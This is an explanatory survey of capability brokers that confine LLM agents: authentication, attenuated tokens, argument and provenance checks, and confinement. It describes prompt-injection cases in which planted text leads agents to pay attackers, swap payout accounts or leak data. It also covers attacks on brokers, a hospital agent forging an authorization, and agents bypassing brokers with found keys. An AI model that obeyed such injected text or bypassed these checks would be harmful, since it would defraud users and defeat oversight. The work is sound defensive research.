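# Capability brokers for AI agents: authentication, confinement, revocation and admission policies

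## What a capability broker does and what it leaves to others

A capability broker is a trusted program that stands between an AI agent and everything outside the agent that it could read or change. The agent here is a large language model running in a loop. The model reads a task and writes a request to use a tool (search a mailbox, query a database, change a firewall rule), ordinary software carries out the request, and the result goes back to the model for the next step. The broker checks each request against a narrow grant of authority and allows only what the grant covers. A separate component, the admission service, applies a set of rules called an admission policy to decide whether the grant should be made.

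### The agent that holds the keys

To do useful work, an agent needs secrets such as an API key for a web service or an SSH key for logging in to a remote machine. According to *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), these are usually left in an environment variable, a local file or a forwarding socket (a channel through which a program can borrow a login key), all of which the agent's own process can reach. Such secrets are bearer credentials, meaning they work for whoever holds them. So when the model makes a tool call, the surrounding software attaches the key, and the remote service accepts it and carries out the request.

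In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a tool description, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. A hijacked agent can leak a key by copying it out or, as Jin and colleagues point out, by paraphrasing or transforming it on its way into a log or a tool parameter. It can also use the key on the attacker's behalf without leaking it. This is harder to defend against because the key is genuine, the account has permission and the request comes from the right machine, so the remote service has no grounds for refusing.

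Connecting more tools makes the problem worse. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor Semgrep, describes a client connected to a file system, a database, a mailbox and a command shell through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. The client holds the authority of all four, and nothing ties a request to the source that prompted it, so a sentence hidden in an email can trigger a shell command.

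*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined the defaults of four real frameworks. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent that made out-of-scope calls, inspected the tool-execution code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's authorization specification. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen had no built-in authorization, and MCP had part of what they were looking for. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells the missing layer, but the finding is modest because, as they acknowledge, none of the three frameworks without authorization is presented as an authorization system.

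### A compiler and a billing file

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) named this pattern and described a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users there could run a Fortran compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on how people used Fortran in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write files in that directory, which also held the billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system found that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

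Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds that none works. The compiler could reject the name of the billing file, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to amend the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Rejecting the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler declare whether it was using the user's authority or its own, but soon had applications that needed more than two authorities. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they took fourteen boolean operators. He attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart.

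An agent is in the compiler's position, except that Tymshare's user had to enter a file name in the slot for file names, whereas an agent receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which text from an untrusted tool gets the agent to use the authority of the human who set the task. On that view, a better-behaved model is at most part of the remedy, and the rest depends on how much authority the agent has available to misuse.

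### Tokens in place of names

Tymshare's system worked like an access control list, which records what each user and program may do to each resource. When a program asks for a file by name, the system looks up who is asking. Ambient authority is permission that a program has only because of the account it runs under, without presenting anything to authorize the particular act.

A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and authorises specified operations on it, so the same token both identifies the resource and grants permission to use it. The term does not refer here to a model's skill. In Hardy's solution, the compiler has one capability for the statistics file, the user gives it another for the debugging output, and the compiler writes to each by presenting the matching token. The user has no capability for the billing file, so cannot pass one to the compiler.

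Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described capabilities in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), two decades before Hardy's article. In their design, each process points to a list of capabilities, and each entry names an object and the access it permits. Hardy knew of capabilities before the billing file went missing, and thought them tidy but perhaps not necessary. He later worked on KeyKOS, an operating system built on them, and reports that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk reduced both kinds of system to a formal programming language and proved them fundamentally different, although a list of who may access each file and a list of which files each program may access might seem to hold the same information.

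Capabilities also allow attenuation, which means deriving a weaker token from a stronger one. In an example from Semgrep's post, an agent summarising first-quarter reports asks for read access to one folder and receives a token that expires in minutes. It can then pass a helper agent a token for a single file. If one of the reports contains an instruction to delete everything, the agent may well try, but the server will refuse because the agent has no token for deletion. Semgrep has proposed this protocol but not tested it, and the aim is to keep a successful injection from doing much harm.

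### Conditions on the checkpoint

None of this helps if there is another way to the file. Complete mediation means that every protected effect passes through the check. It is one of three conditions that security engineers place on a reference monitor, the part of a system that enforces access rules. James Anderson introduced the reference monitor in a 1972 paper. The current American wording, in CSF Tools' *AC-25* (a copy of the control with that number in the federal catalogue SP 800-53), calls for a monitor that is "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to be subject to analysis and testing".

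For an agent broker, "always invoked" is probably the hardest of these requirements to meet. An agent with a shell and an open network connection can skip the broker and call a service directly with any key it finds. Blocking such side paths is part of what Butler Lampson called the confinement problem. To be tamper-proof, a broker must at least run outside the agent's process, where nothing the model writes can alter the check.

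Dantuluri and Sundi's prototype broker is about 160 lines of Python. It checks the token's signature, whether it has been revoked, whether the caller is its proper holder, and whether the request falls within its restrictions. It never consults a language model. The broker is this small partly because a separate system establishes who the caller is, so a reviewer would have to trust more code than those 160 lines.

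### Four roles and a firewall

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) illustrates the division of work with an operations agent, which manages cloud servers. To make a new service reachable, the agent proposes opening port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, to the internal address range 10.0.0.0/16. Three other components handle the proposal before the firewall changes.

| Role | Question it answers | In the example |
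|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes | What change would get the task done? | Asks for port 443 to open to the address range |
| The admission service decides | Given the policy and the evidence, should this change go ahead? | Signs a certificate for that rule, or refuses |
| The broker enforces | Is this request exactly what the service admitted, and does the admission still hold? | Compares request and certificate, then calls the cloud provider |
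| The target system executes | Does this call come from an identity that may make it? | Changes the rule for the broker and turns everyone else away |

Ordinary cloud access control covers only the last row. He and Yu object that once an agent's account may edit firewalls, it may make any edit a hijacked model comes up with. A companion paper, He and Yu's *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), describes the admission service, which issues an admission certificate, a signed record of the decision that the broker verifies before it acts. If the agent still has cloud credentials, it can bypass this procedure, and the certificate is then only a record for auditors. A broker without an admission service will enforce any grant it receives, including an unwise one.

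Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes an identity, from authorization, which establishes that this identity may do a particular thing. A broker that has authenticated the operations agent must still find out whether the agent may open this port, for this task, on behalf of this person.

Designers disagree about whether deciding and enforcing need separate programs. Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, forbids the component that approves requests to touch any credential and the component that dispenses credentials to make policy, so that taking over one does not give an attacker control of the other. Jin and colleagues put policy and execution in the same local broker. That seems a reasonable simplification for a single machine, though one serious bug could expose both.

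The admission service makes two decisions that call for different kinds of evidence. Artifact admission decides whether to let a tool, a skill (a packaged ability that an agent can load) or a tool server into the system at all. Action admission decides whether one proposed action, with its concrete arguments, can go forward to execution. A firewall tool with clean code, a known publisher and an accurate description may deserve to pass the first check. But the same tool can open port 443 to the internal range or port 22, the port for remote logins, to the entire internet, and only a check that looks at the arguments can tell these requests apart. He and Yu's service refuses the port 22 request. Tools still need their own check, because a poisoned tool can receive a harmless-looking request and do something else. Jin and colleagues list poisoned skills and poisoned MCP servers among the current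 threats to agents.

### Three designs under one name

People call at least three different things a broker, and the protection they give varies a good deal.

Some brokers hand out short-lived credentials, which Hartman's draft recommends wherever the service supports them. The broker keeps the long-lived key in a vault, uses it to obtain a narrower, temporary credential, and gives that to the agent, which then calls the service directly. The large cloud providers already support this, calls do not queue at the broker, and a stolen credential expires within seconds or minutes. Until it expires, however, the agent holds a real credential in memory, and the broker does not see what the agent does with it. Such a broker mediates the issuing of authority but leaves each use of it to the target system, which may offer only coarse permissions. For old services, the draft allows a weaker fallback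 in which the agent gets the long-lived key itself and the broker schedules its revocation. Hartman advises against this for anything new. The draft has no formal standing. Hartman submitted it as an individual, no standards stream has adopted it, and it expired on 30 September 2026.

Dantuluri and Sundi's broker checks an agent's token on every tool call before forwarding the call, so individual actions as well as grants are visible to the broker. The token works only at the broker and only for that agent. A tool behind such a broker may still need its own keys for the services it uses, and the token check doesn't protect those keys.

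CapSeal keeps the secret and performs the action itself. An agent might ask for permission to send one kind of request to one path on one host, with a body that fits a fixed template. The broker returns a handle that works only in that agent's session. When the agent uses the handle, the broker checks the request, inserts the key, makes the call, and strips any credentials from the response before returning it. For remote logins, the broker runs an approved command itself on a host whose cryptographic identity it has on record, and never gives the agent a channel for signing. He and Yu's broker also performs the action itself, using short-lived credentials that it mints and never gives to the agent.

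The distinction between forwarding and performing is not entirely clear. Hartman's draft also describes a proxy that adds the real key to a request the agent has composed and sends it on. Jin and colleagues are wary of general-purpose proxies, which leave the agent free to redirect requests or change their contents. Their stricter version and Hartman's proxy share two drawbacks. The broker has to understand the request format of every service it covers, and the agent loses access to all of those services when the broker goes down.

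### Whom the designs trust

These designs have mostly the same threat model. They treat the agent and everything it reads as untrusted. Dantuluri and Sundi's version is the strictest. They assume that the attacker writes every word of the model's output, and ask whether the agent can still do no more than someone explicitly delegated to it. The trusted components are the broker, its keys, the admission service if there is one, and the target system's own access rules.

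These guarantees depend heavily on parts of the system that are assumed to be trustworthy. The guarantee from He and Yu holds only if the target refuses changes from every identity outside the broker's control, apart from separately guarded emergency accounts. That depends on how someone has configured the cloud account, and the broker's code cannot ensure it. Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker has no administrator access to the machine on which the broker runs. Dantuluri and Sundi tested their own assumption that an attacker cannot present the victim's identity. A stolen token was useless to an attacker with a different identity, but it worked when they let the attacker present the victim's. They report this as a stated assumption and not a flaw, which is fair, provided that whoever deploys the system has read the assumption.

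A broker that holds other people's keys is also an attractive target. Hartman cites the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a gateway that thousands of companies use to reach AI providers. Attackers put a credential stealer into its published packages and stole an estimated 300 gigabytes or more of compressed credentials. Hartman uses the episode to argue for brokers, but it is also a warning about them, because LiteLLM held keys on its users' behalf, as does any broker that keeps the secret.

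Even if every trusted part holds, the broker limits how much a hijacked agent can do but cannot determine whose purpose a permitted act serves. If an agent has permission to email customers, an attacker who hijacks it can dictate those emails, and the broker will allow them. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of a token that allows reading documents and sending email, which does not prevent an agent from reading a confidential document and mailing it to an outsider. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and list limits on such combinations among the main gaps that remain open.

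## Authenticating the caller and issuing a narrow capability

Before a broker can compare a request with a grant, it has to establish who is making the request and for whom. A person logs in and gives a task to an agent, which runs as an ordinary process on the operating system. That agent may start other agents for parts of the task, and any of them may call the broker. The broker has to authenticate the person, whose authority the agents use, and also each process, because otherwise it cannot distinguish the agent that received a grant from another program with a copy of it.

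*Delegated Authority Evaluations* (2026), a working-group draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, explains why giving every agent its own account works badly. Some agents exist for only seconds, and an agent cannot be held accountable for its actions, so responsibility has to trace back to whoever set the task. People often let the agent impersonate them instead, for example by pasting their own access token into its prompt. The service's log then records the agent's actions as the user's, and nobody can revoke the agent's access without revoking the user's too.

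### A genuine caller without authority

An authenticated agent may still ask for something that nobody delegated to it. Fenoglio and Treleaven (2026), in *Federated Computing as Code*, separate three questions that security systems often treat as one: who a caller is, what it may do, and under which authority it may do it. They write about hospitals and companies that compute on each other's data, not about agents, but the distinction applies to agents too. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) similarly separates identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which limits the authority that each agent receives.

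*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) simulates a medical reimbursement that passes between agents over Agent2Agent, a protocol for exchanging tasks between agents. The patient's agent writes an authorization, the hospital's agent validates the claim, and the insurer's agent makes the decision. Each agent signs its own requests with a private key. But the authorization travels alongside in a record that carries an HMAC, a keyed checksum, and the agents that create or verify these records all share one key.

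Anyone who can check an HMAC can produce one. When Donno and colleagues let the hospital's agent misbehave, it raised the authorized maximum from EUR 120 to EUR 9,000, recomputed the checksum and signed the request with its own legitimate key. The request passed the checks on both the caller and the authorization. The insurer's agent had correctly identified the hospital but could not tell that the patient's agent had never authorized EUR 9,000.

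The design rejected 14 of 15 other attacks. In the one it accepted, the attacker expanded the scope passed from patient to hospital to include permission to approve reimbursements. The verifier checked that the right parties appeared in the right order, but not whether the scope had grown. Donno and colleagues ran this test on the path verifier alone, so the attack does not bypass the whole system. But the prototype lacked two things a broker needs: a record of authority that intermediaries cannot rewrite, and a comparison of each grant with the one it came from.

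### A broker that expects a hijacked model

Dantuluri and Sundi's small broker has both. It starts by requiring every agent to prove its workload identity, a cryptographic credential for a running program instead of a person. The design follows SPIFFE, an open standard under which the infrastructure certifies each process's identity and replaces its credential automatically.

Next, the user logs in through OpenID Connect, a widely used login protocol. That login becomes the root of a capability token that defines what the first agent may do on the user's behalf.

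If the first agent needs help from a sub-agent, it cannot just forward its token. It asks the broker to issue the sub-agent a new token that covers only the subtask, expires soon, and names the sub-agent's workload identity as its only permitted holder. The broker refuses the exchange unless the requesting agent is the named holder of the parent token. OAuth, the common standard for letting one service act for a user at another, already has a token exchange that can record the chain of parties. *Bounded Agents* points out that recording the chain does not narrow the token's permissions. In Dantuluri and Sundi's design, an exchange can add restrictions but never remove them.

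When the sub-agent calls a tool, the broker verifies the token's signature and checks that nobody has revoked the token or any of its ancestors. It then compares the caller's workload identity with the one in the token, tests the request against the restrictions, and appends the delegation chain to a tamper-evident log. These tokens also rely on an HMAC, but only the broker has the key, so a sub-agent cannot do what the hospital's agent did. Every hop therefore requires a round trip to the broker. DIF describes an alternative in which each holder signs the next token with its own key, so the chain can grow even when no server is reachable.

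Dantuluri and Sundi compared the broker with a runtime they wrote to reflect what they regard as common practice. In that runtime, the first agent gets one broad bearer credential, passes it unchanged to its sub-agents, and leaves the model to decide how to use it. They attacked both systems with a manipulated agent that misused its own authority, a stolen token, an agent that tried to use tools outside its task, and a compromised sub-agent. All four attacks succeeded against the runtime and failed against the broker.

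They then tried 11 attacks on the broker's own design, including guessing the secret, stripping or widening restrictions, rebinding a stolen token to another process, and delegating a token that the attacker didn't hold. The broker withstood all 11 and rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. They also created 2,000 random delegations in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible pairings of tool and resource, and counted how many pairings a compromised sub-agent could reach. With the broad credential, it could reach all 8,100 every time. With the broker, it could reach exactly the pairings in its subtask, 1.5 on average. On a laptop, each check took about 2.6 microseconds and each exchange about 5.4.

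Most of these results follow from the design. A correct HMAC should reject any number of random forgeries, and a token that lists 1.5 actions permits 1.5 actions. The numbers are good evidence that the code does what Dantuluri and Sundi intended, but weaker evidence about a real deployment, because no language model took part, the code is unreleased, and a production system would have to translate real tool calls into those abstract pairings. The result for the manipulated agent also needs careful reading, because this broker can stop an agent from misusing authority it really has only if the misuse falls outside the narrowed grant. For example, a token that specifies a payment tool and an account does not restrict who gets paid.

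Dantuluri and Sundi also compared nine existing standards with their requirements. By their reading, each supplies some of the parts, but no standard profile describes a token that is at once narrower than its parent, tied to the receiving process, short-lived, and checked outside the model.

### Why the thief's copy fails

Anyone who has a bearer token can use it. DIF notes that tokens tend to appear in logs and in the text that an agent's model reads, so copies are easy to get.

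Proof of possession requires the caller to show that it holds a private key as well as the token. The token identifies the matching public key. For each request, the caller signs a fresh statement with the private key, and the service verifies the signature with the public key. A thief who finds the token in a log can present it but cannot produce the signature without the private key.

There are several ways to tie a token to its caller. In DPoP, an extension of OAuth, the caller signs the method and address of each request, so an intercepted proof for reading one record can't be used to delete another. Mutual TLS ties the token to the certificate the client presents when opening an encrypted connection. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose that the service send a random string for the agent's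 side to sign, so that an old signature can't be reused.

A fresh signature doesn't show that the authorization behind it is unused. Donno and colleagues therefore keep a list of request numbers that the verifier has already seen and a separate list of authorization numbers. Without the second list, a legitimate caller could sign a new request that reuses an authorization.

All of this depends on keeping the private key out of a thief's reach, as Dantuluri and Sundi's test with a stolen identity showed. Subramanian and Sengupta, like DIF, want a separate component to hold the key and sign for the agent, so that a hijacked agent cannot leak the key.

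OAuth's current security guidance recommends proof of possession but doesn't require it, and DIF reports that most deployments still issue plain bearer tokens. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues, who found that more than 40 percent of 7,973 live remote MCP servers exposed tools without authentication. All 119 OAuth-enabled servers that Zhou and colleagues tested had at least one authentication flaw.

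Binding a token to its holder also doesn't protect against an attacker who hijacks the holder. The hijacked agent will sign the attacker's request with the right key, from the right process, and the proof will verify.

### What a list of tools leaves open

In most agent frameworks, the main limit on a hijacked agent is the list of tools a developer has given it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines whether frameworks also check the concrete argument values after the model outputs a tool call and before the tool runs. The title uses "capability" loosely to mean a tool on the agent's list. The audit covered the public source code of specific versions of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service.

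By default, none of the frameworks had one. LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool's name, usually validate the shape of the input, and run the tool. A developer can add a human approval step, but the frameworks don't require one, and their callbacks for observing calls cannot reliably block them. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and passes on whatever arguments the model supplied. If the name is wrong, LlamaIndex reports the error to the model but raises no security event.

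Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and supports restricted keys, both of which limit the kinds of operation an agent can perform. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the amount, currency, customer or redirect address that the model chooses. Stripe's remote server, which Mellafe Zuvic's audit did not examine, may check more. Mellafe Zuvic reports these as design choices that leave authorization to the developer and does not claim a software vulnerability.

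Suppose an agent has a tool for changing the account into which a payment service pays a shop's takings. Access to the tool lets the agent change the account but doesn't restrict which account it may name. An attacker's account number would pass validation because it has the right format. Mellafe Zuvic issued such a call on LangChain, with a mocked shop behind the tool, and the attacker's account replaced the shop's. A companion test reproduced the gap in LlamaIndex.

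The same call failed when it went through ScopeGate, a rule-based check that Mellafe Zuvic wrote. ScopeGate refuses any tool that the operator's policy doesn't mention. It then compares protected arguments with a list of approved values, checks that an amount is a finite number below a ceiling, and, for tools that need one, requires a key that prevents accidental repeats. None of 48 handwritten bypass attempts got through the final version. An earlier version had let one through because an amount of NaN ("not a number") passed a simple comparison with the ceiling. In an adaptive test, a language model read the reasons for each refusal and tried again for 40 rounds. ScopeGate denied all 29 of the model's unauthorized attempts and allowed all ten benign controls. These tests were small, and Mellafe Zuvic was testing a defence that he or she had written. The paper limits the finding of zero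 successful bypasses to the attacks and budget used.

Models vary widely in how often they attempt such a call. In Mellafe Zuvic's companion benchmark of 27 models, the average rate of attempted unauthorized calls was 60.3 percent for 12 cheaper models and 18.9 percent for 15 flagships, although some flagships also had high rates. It would be unwise to rely on either figure when designing a payment system.

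ScopeGate works only if the approved values never come from a model, even indirectly. If the agent could add an account to the approved list, a prompt injection that corrupted the call could also corrupt the list.

### Seven checks before a token

An operator can list a shop's payout accounts in advance, but not everyone whom a user may someday want to pay. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, deal with this by tracking where each argument came from. Their system sits between an agent and its MCP tools and issues a capability token for each proposed call. Take their sample banking policy and a user who asks the agent to send money to a named friend. The agent proposes the transfer and declares a purpose, and the policy engine issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

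1. The agent is not in the sandbox to which the system confines agents after repeated anomalies.
2. The requested tool matches an entry in the catalogue of known capabilities.
3. Every protected argument has support from a trusted source. For a transfer, the protected argument is the recipient.
4. The policy permits the declared purpose for this tool. Here it must be paying a bill or sending a payment.
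5. The agent's trust score is high enough, which for transfers means at least 0.8.
6. The agent already holds valid tokens, from the same session, for any steps that must come first. A transfer requires a token for reading the balance.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with tokens that the agent already holds in that session.

The engine then signs a token that names the agent, session, action, resource and purpose. Under the sample policy, the token expires after 30 seconds and allows one call. When the agent uses the token, a separate gateway verifies its signature, expiry, revocation status and remaining calls, and checks that the agent, action and resource match those named in the token.

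The declared purpose gives limited protection because the model writes it. A hijacked model can declare that it is paying a bill while it pays the attacker. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge this limitation. They use the declaration to tie the token to one approved purpose, so that the agent cannot get the token for one purpose and use it for another.

The provenance check, which tests where a value came from, is the more important one. A policy author marks the user's instruction and certain application fields as trusted, and free text from documents or tool results as untrusted. The system records the values that arrive through each. If the friend's name appears in the user's request, the transfer can proceed, even if the name also appears in an email. The engine refuses a transfer if the attacker's account number appears only in a transaction note that the agent has read. This rule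 will presumably block some honest requests too. If a user writes "pay the attached invoice" without naming the payee, the engine has no trusted value to match unless the policy marks the invoice's payee field as trusted.

The trust score might also let an attacker who cannot steal anything stop legitimate payments. The score starts at 0.8 by default. Each anomaly, including a refusal, multiplies it by 0.7, while each normal outcome closes only one percent of the gap between the score and 1. The sample policy's threshold for sending money is 0.8, so a single refusal would lower the agent's score from the default to 0.56, and the agent would need about eighty normal outcomes before it could send money again.

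Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public prompt-injection benchmarks. AgentDojo has 949 attacked tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office settings, and InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% / 5.09% | 73.61% / 74.88% |
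| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% / 0.00% | 75.68% / 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% / 8.63% | 74.10% / 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% / 0.00% | 72.96% / 65.37% |

With no attack under way, AgentCap lowered the task completion rate by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points, with the largest drop for GPT-4o on InjecAgent. Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o were meant only to produce a misleading text reply, which no check on tool calls can catch. In others, the policy had left an argument unprotected or had not labeled a field as untrusted.

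These are large reductions, and the zeros for GPT-5.4 are impressive, but the tests favoured the defence. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote each AgentDojo policy by hand from the tool definitions and the benchmark's own descriptions of its user tasks. They froze the policies before the runs, and no rule matches a particular attack, but a bank would not have such a complete description of what its customers will ask for. The attacks were the benchmarks' standard ones, not designed to get around AgentCap, and they ran each condition only once.

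The comparison with Progent, an earlier system in which a model writes the policy at run time, has a similar problem, because some of the difference in results must come from who wrote the policies. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 59.64 percent of AgentDojo's user tasks under attack, and AgentCap completed 74.88 percent.

Writing policies by hand isn't easy either. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran an automatic analyser on their customer-service policy, which has only eight capabilities, they found that no agent could delete a customer, because the prerequisite for deletion conflicted with an exclusion rule. The banking policy had a similar mistake.

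### Handing on less than you hold

AgentCap lets an agent delegate a token within the same session. The child token must keep the parent's action and resource. Its call budget and lifetime cannot exceed the parent's, and it must allow fewer further delegations. These rules keep authority from growing, but they narrow it only coarsely. For example, a supervisor with access to a folder cannot use them to give a helper access to a single file.

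Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, allow a grant to narrow in more ways. Each of their grants names a holder and a purpose, the labels of the data that the holder may move, the permitted operations and destinations, and the remaining delegation depth. It also carries a flag that shows whether someone has revoked it. The monitor that keeps these grants has four operations:

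- MintRoot creates the first grant from the user's task, using a trusted component called the adapter.
- Delegate creates a child grant, provided that the parent is still active and the child stays within it.
- Authorize permits or denies a proposed action under an existing grant.
- Revoke withdraws a grant and everything derived from it.

L, O and S are the parent's sets of labels, operations and destinations, d is its remaining depth, and primes mark the child's values. Delegate requires L′ ⊆ L, O′ ⊆ O, S′ ⊆ S and d′ < d, and the child's purpose must be the parent's purpose or a sub-purpose of it. Authorize checks a single action. The actor must hold the grant; the action's purpose, data, operation and destination must fall within the grant; and every ancestor must still be active.

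Tran-Truong and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract. The agent may read, transform and send the confidential text, and may delegate. It allows a formatting worker to transform the text and send it, but only in the reply to the user. The contract contains an instruction to send its restrictive covenants to an outside web address. If the worker tries to do this, Authorize rejects the request because the address is not one of the worker's permitted destinations. If the first agent asks for a worker that can send to the address, Delegate rejects the request before the worker receives anything.

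The evaluation began with 45 simulated attacks and 45 matching harmless actions, and the monitor decided all 90 correctly. Tran-Truong and colleagues describe this as a check that the code matches the specification, since any correct implementation would pass it. They also gave two small open models the same injected material. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's intended action in 42 of 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and the monitor blocked all of these proposals.

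A harder test used 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the authority they had. Without protection, 18 leaked data. DelegateGuard let 3 through, which is no better than a plain list of allowed destinations. In another test, a worker sent the wrong data to an allowed destination or acted after the user had cancelled the task. The list permitted all ten of these actions and DelegateGuard permitted none.

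All three leaks went through the code-review task, whose legitimate output is a comment that outsiders can read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can prevent such leaks. The monitor decides by holder, purpose, label, operation, destination and lineage, without inspecting the content. A harmless comment and one that contains the secret can match on all of those, so a monitor that permits the first must also permit the second. The proof is short and almost restates the assumption, but designers can use it to see exactly where to add content inspection. A filter that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of five legitimate actions.

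The same weakness appeared when Qwen2.5-7B ran whole workflows over several turns. Of 45 attacked runs, 38 leaked without the monitor. With it, 9 leaked, all in code review. The model completed the task in all 45 harmless runs.

The most practical result is that a mistake in the first grant can let attacks through. Tran-Truong and colleagues changed the adapter so that it added one external web address to the grant for convenience, and 30 of the 45 original attacks then succeeded because the monitor enforced exactly the grant it was given. Other mistakes in the adapter, such as a wrong data label or a missing permission to send, stopped legitimate work instead.

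When one agent calls another in a chain, AAuth, a draft protocol from one of OAuth's co-authors, deliberately drops the rule that a child may only have less authority. As DIF describes it, a server acting for the user judges each hop against the overall mission, which AAuth's specification describes as more flexible than comparing sets of permissions. This may well suit services that need access their caller never had. But nobody can confirm the limit by comparing two tokens, so enforcement depends entirely on the server's judgement. DIF also doubts rules that forbid further delegation, because an agent that may not delegate can still forward another agent's requests as its own or share its key, and the delegation then goes unrecorded. The same objection applies to depth limits like AgentCap's or DelegateGuard's.

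### Two hops on the way to Paris

Subramanian and Sengupta describe a user in Los Angeles who wants a holiday for two in Paris on a budget of USD 5,000. The user gives the job to a coordinating agent, Atlas, which gives the flights to another agent, Skyway, with a budget of USD 1,500. Both agents may search and place holds, but neither may pay until the user has seen the plan. Suppose a broker like Dantuluri and Sundi's issues the tokens. The budgets and the ban on paying come from Subramanian and Sengupta's proposal, which they have not evaluated. The lifetimes and depths are illustrative.

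| Field | Atlas's token | Skyway's token |
|---|---|---|
| On whose behalf | The user | The user |
| Permitted holder | Atlas, identified by its public key | Skyway, identified by its public key |
| Parent | The user's login | Atlas's token |
| Resources | Flights, hotels, restaurants and local transport for this trip | Flights for this trip |
| Actions | Search, hold, delegate | Search, hold |
| Spending limit | USD 5,000 | USD 1,500 |
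| Lifetime | One hour | Five minutes |
| Further delegations | 1 | 0 |

Atlas reads a hotel's web page that contains a hidden instruction to pay a deposit immediately. It sends the broker a request to pay USD 400, with its own token and a valid signature. The broker confirms that the caller is Atlas, that the token is current, and that USD 400 is below the limit. It refuses because payment is not a permitted action. To pay, Atlas would need a new token, which Subramanian and Sengupta's scheme issues only after the user approves the whole plan.

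Skyway finds seats for USD 1,900 and asks to hold them. Holding is permitted and the user's budget would cover the price, but Skyway's token has a limit of USD 1,500, so the broker refuses. Skyway can't use Atlas's token instead, because it can't produce Atlas's signature. It can report back to Atlas, which can ask the broker for a Skyway token with a higher limit, up to USD 5,000.

The attenuation rule compares each child token with its parent but not with its siblings. Atlas could give Skyway USD 5,000 and the hotel agent another USD 5,000. Both tokens would pass the test, but together the two agents could hold bookings worth twice the user's budget. AgentCap's rule for call budgets has the same form. To enforce the limit the user set, the broker has to keep a running total for the whole family of tokens and update it correctly when two agents spend at the same moment.

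## Confining the agent to the broker

The spending limit on Skyway's token matters only if Skyway has to use the token. If it found the airline's API key in a settings file, it could book the USD 1,900 seats directly, and the broker would never see the request. Confinement means closing off such alternatives, but the word covers three separate guarantees:

- Credential confinement means that the agent never holds the secrets that outside services accept.
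- Effect confinement means that the agent cannot reach or change anything outside itself except through the broker.
- Data confinement means that information the agent has read cannot leave through a tool that the agent may use.

A system can provide credential and effect confinement and still leak data. Suppose a company asks a coding agent why its invoicing program rounds some totals wrongly. The agent runs in a container whose only connection is to the broker. The broker holds the key for a cloud language model and forwards requests only to that model. The project directory, which the agent may read, contains a file of real customer records that someone once used for testing. To find the rounding error, the agent copies several of these records into its next request, which the broker forwards to the cloud model.

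An agent can send customer records to another company's servers even when the key stays in the broker and every request goes through the broker. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a leak of this form. The paper points out that a sandbox cannot catch the leak because the sandbox permits both the file read and the model call, and the leak is the flow of data from one to the other.

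### A broker that keeps the key

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a proxy that adds the key to requests, like the one in Hartman's draft. CapSeal, the stricter broker from Jin and colleagues, makes several more checks before using the key.

The agent's software first registers a session over a Unix domain socket, which connects two processes on the same machine. The operating system identifies the connecting process to the broker, so the agent cannot pose as a different one. The agent then requests a capability, referring to the secret by a label and proposing a scope. The broker's policy engine can grant the request, refuse it or require extra approval.

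If the policy engine grants the agent's request, the agent receives a handle. Each time the agent uses the handle, it must send a sequence number higher than the last, a random value it has not used before, and a current timestamp, so anyone who records a request and sends it again will fail. The broker also checks that the handle is still valid and has calls left, and it consults the policy again. If an external policy engine makes this second decision and does not answer in time, the broker refuses the call.

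The broker only then passes the request to an executor, the component that uses the secret. The HTTP executor checks the request against the scope, limits the size of the body, and rejects any authorization header the agent supplied. The scope's template for the body controls its form but not its content, so the free-text field of a chat request can hold customer records as easily as a question.

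The SSH executor checks the user, the command, the number of arguments and the host's recorded identity. Existing tools that use a login key through a forwarding socket won't work with this executor unless someone adapts them.

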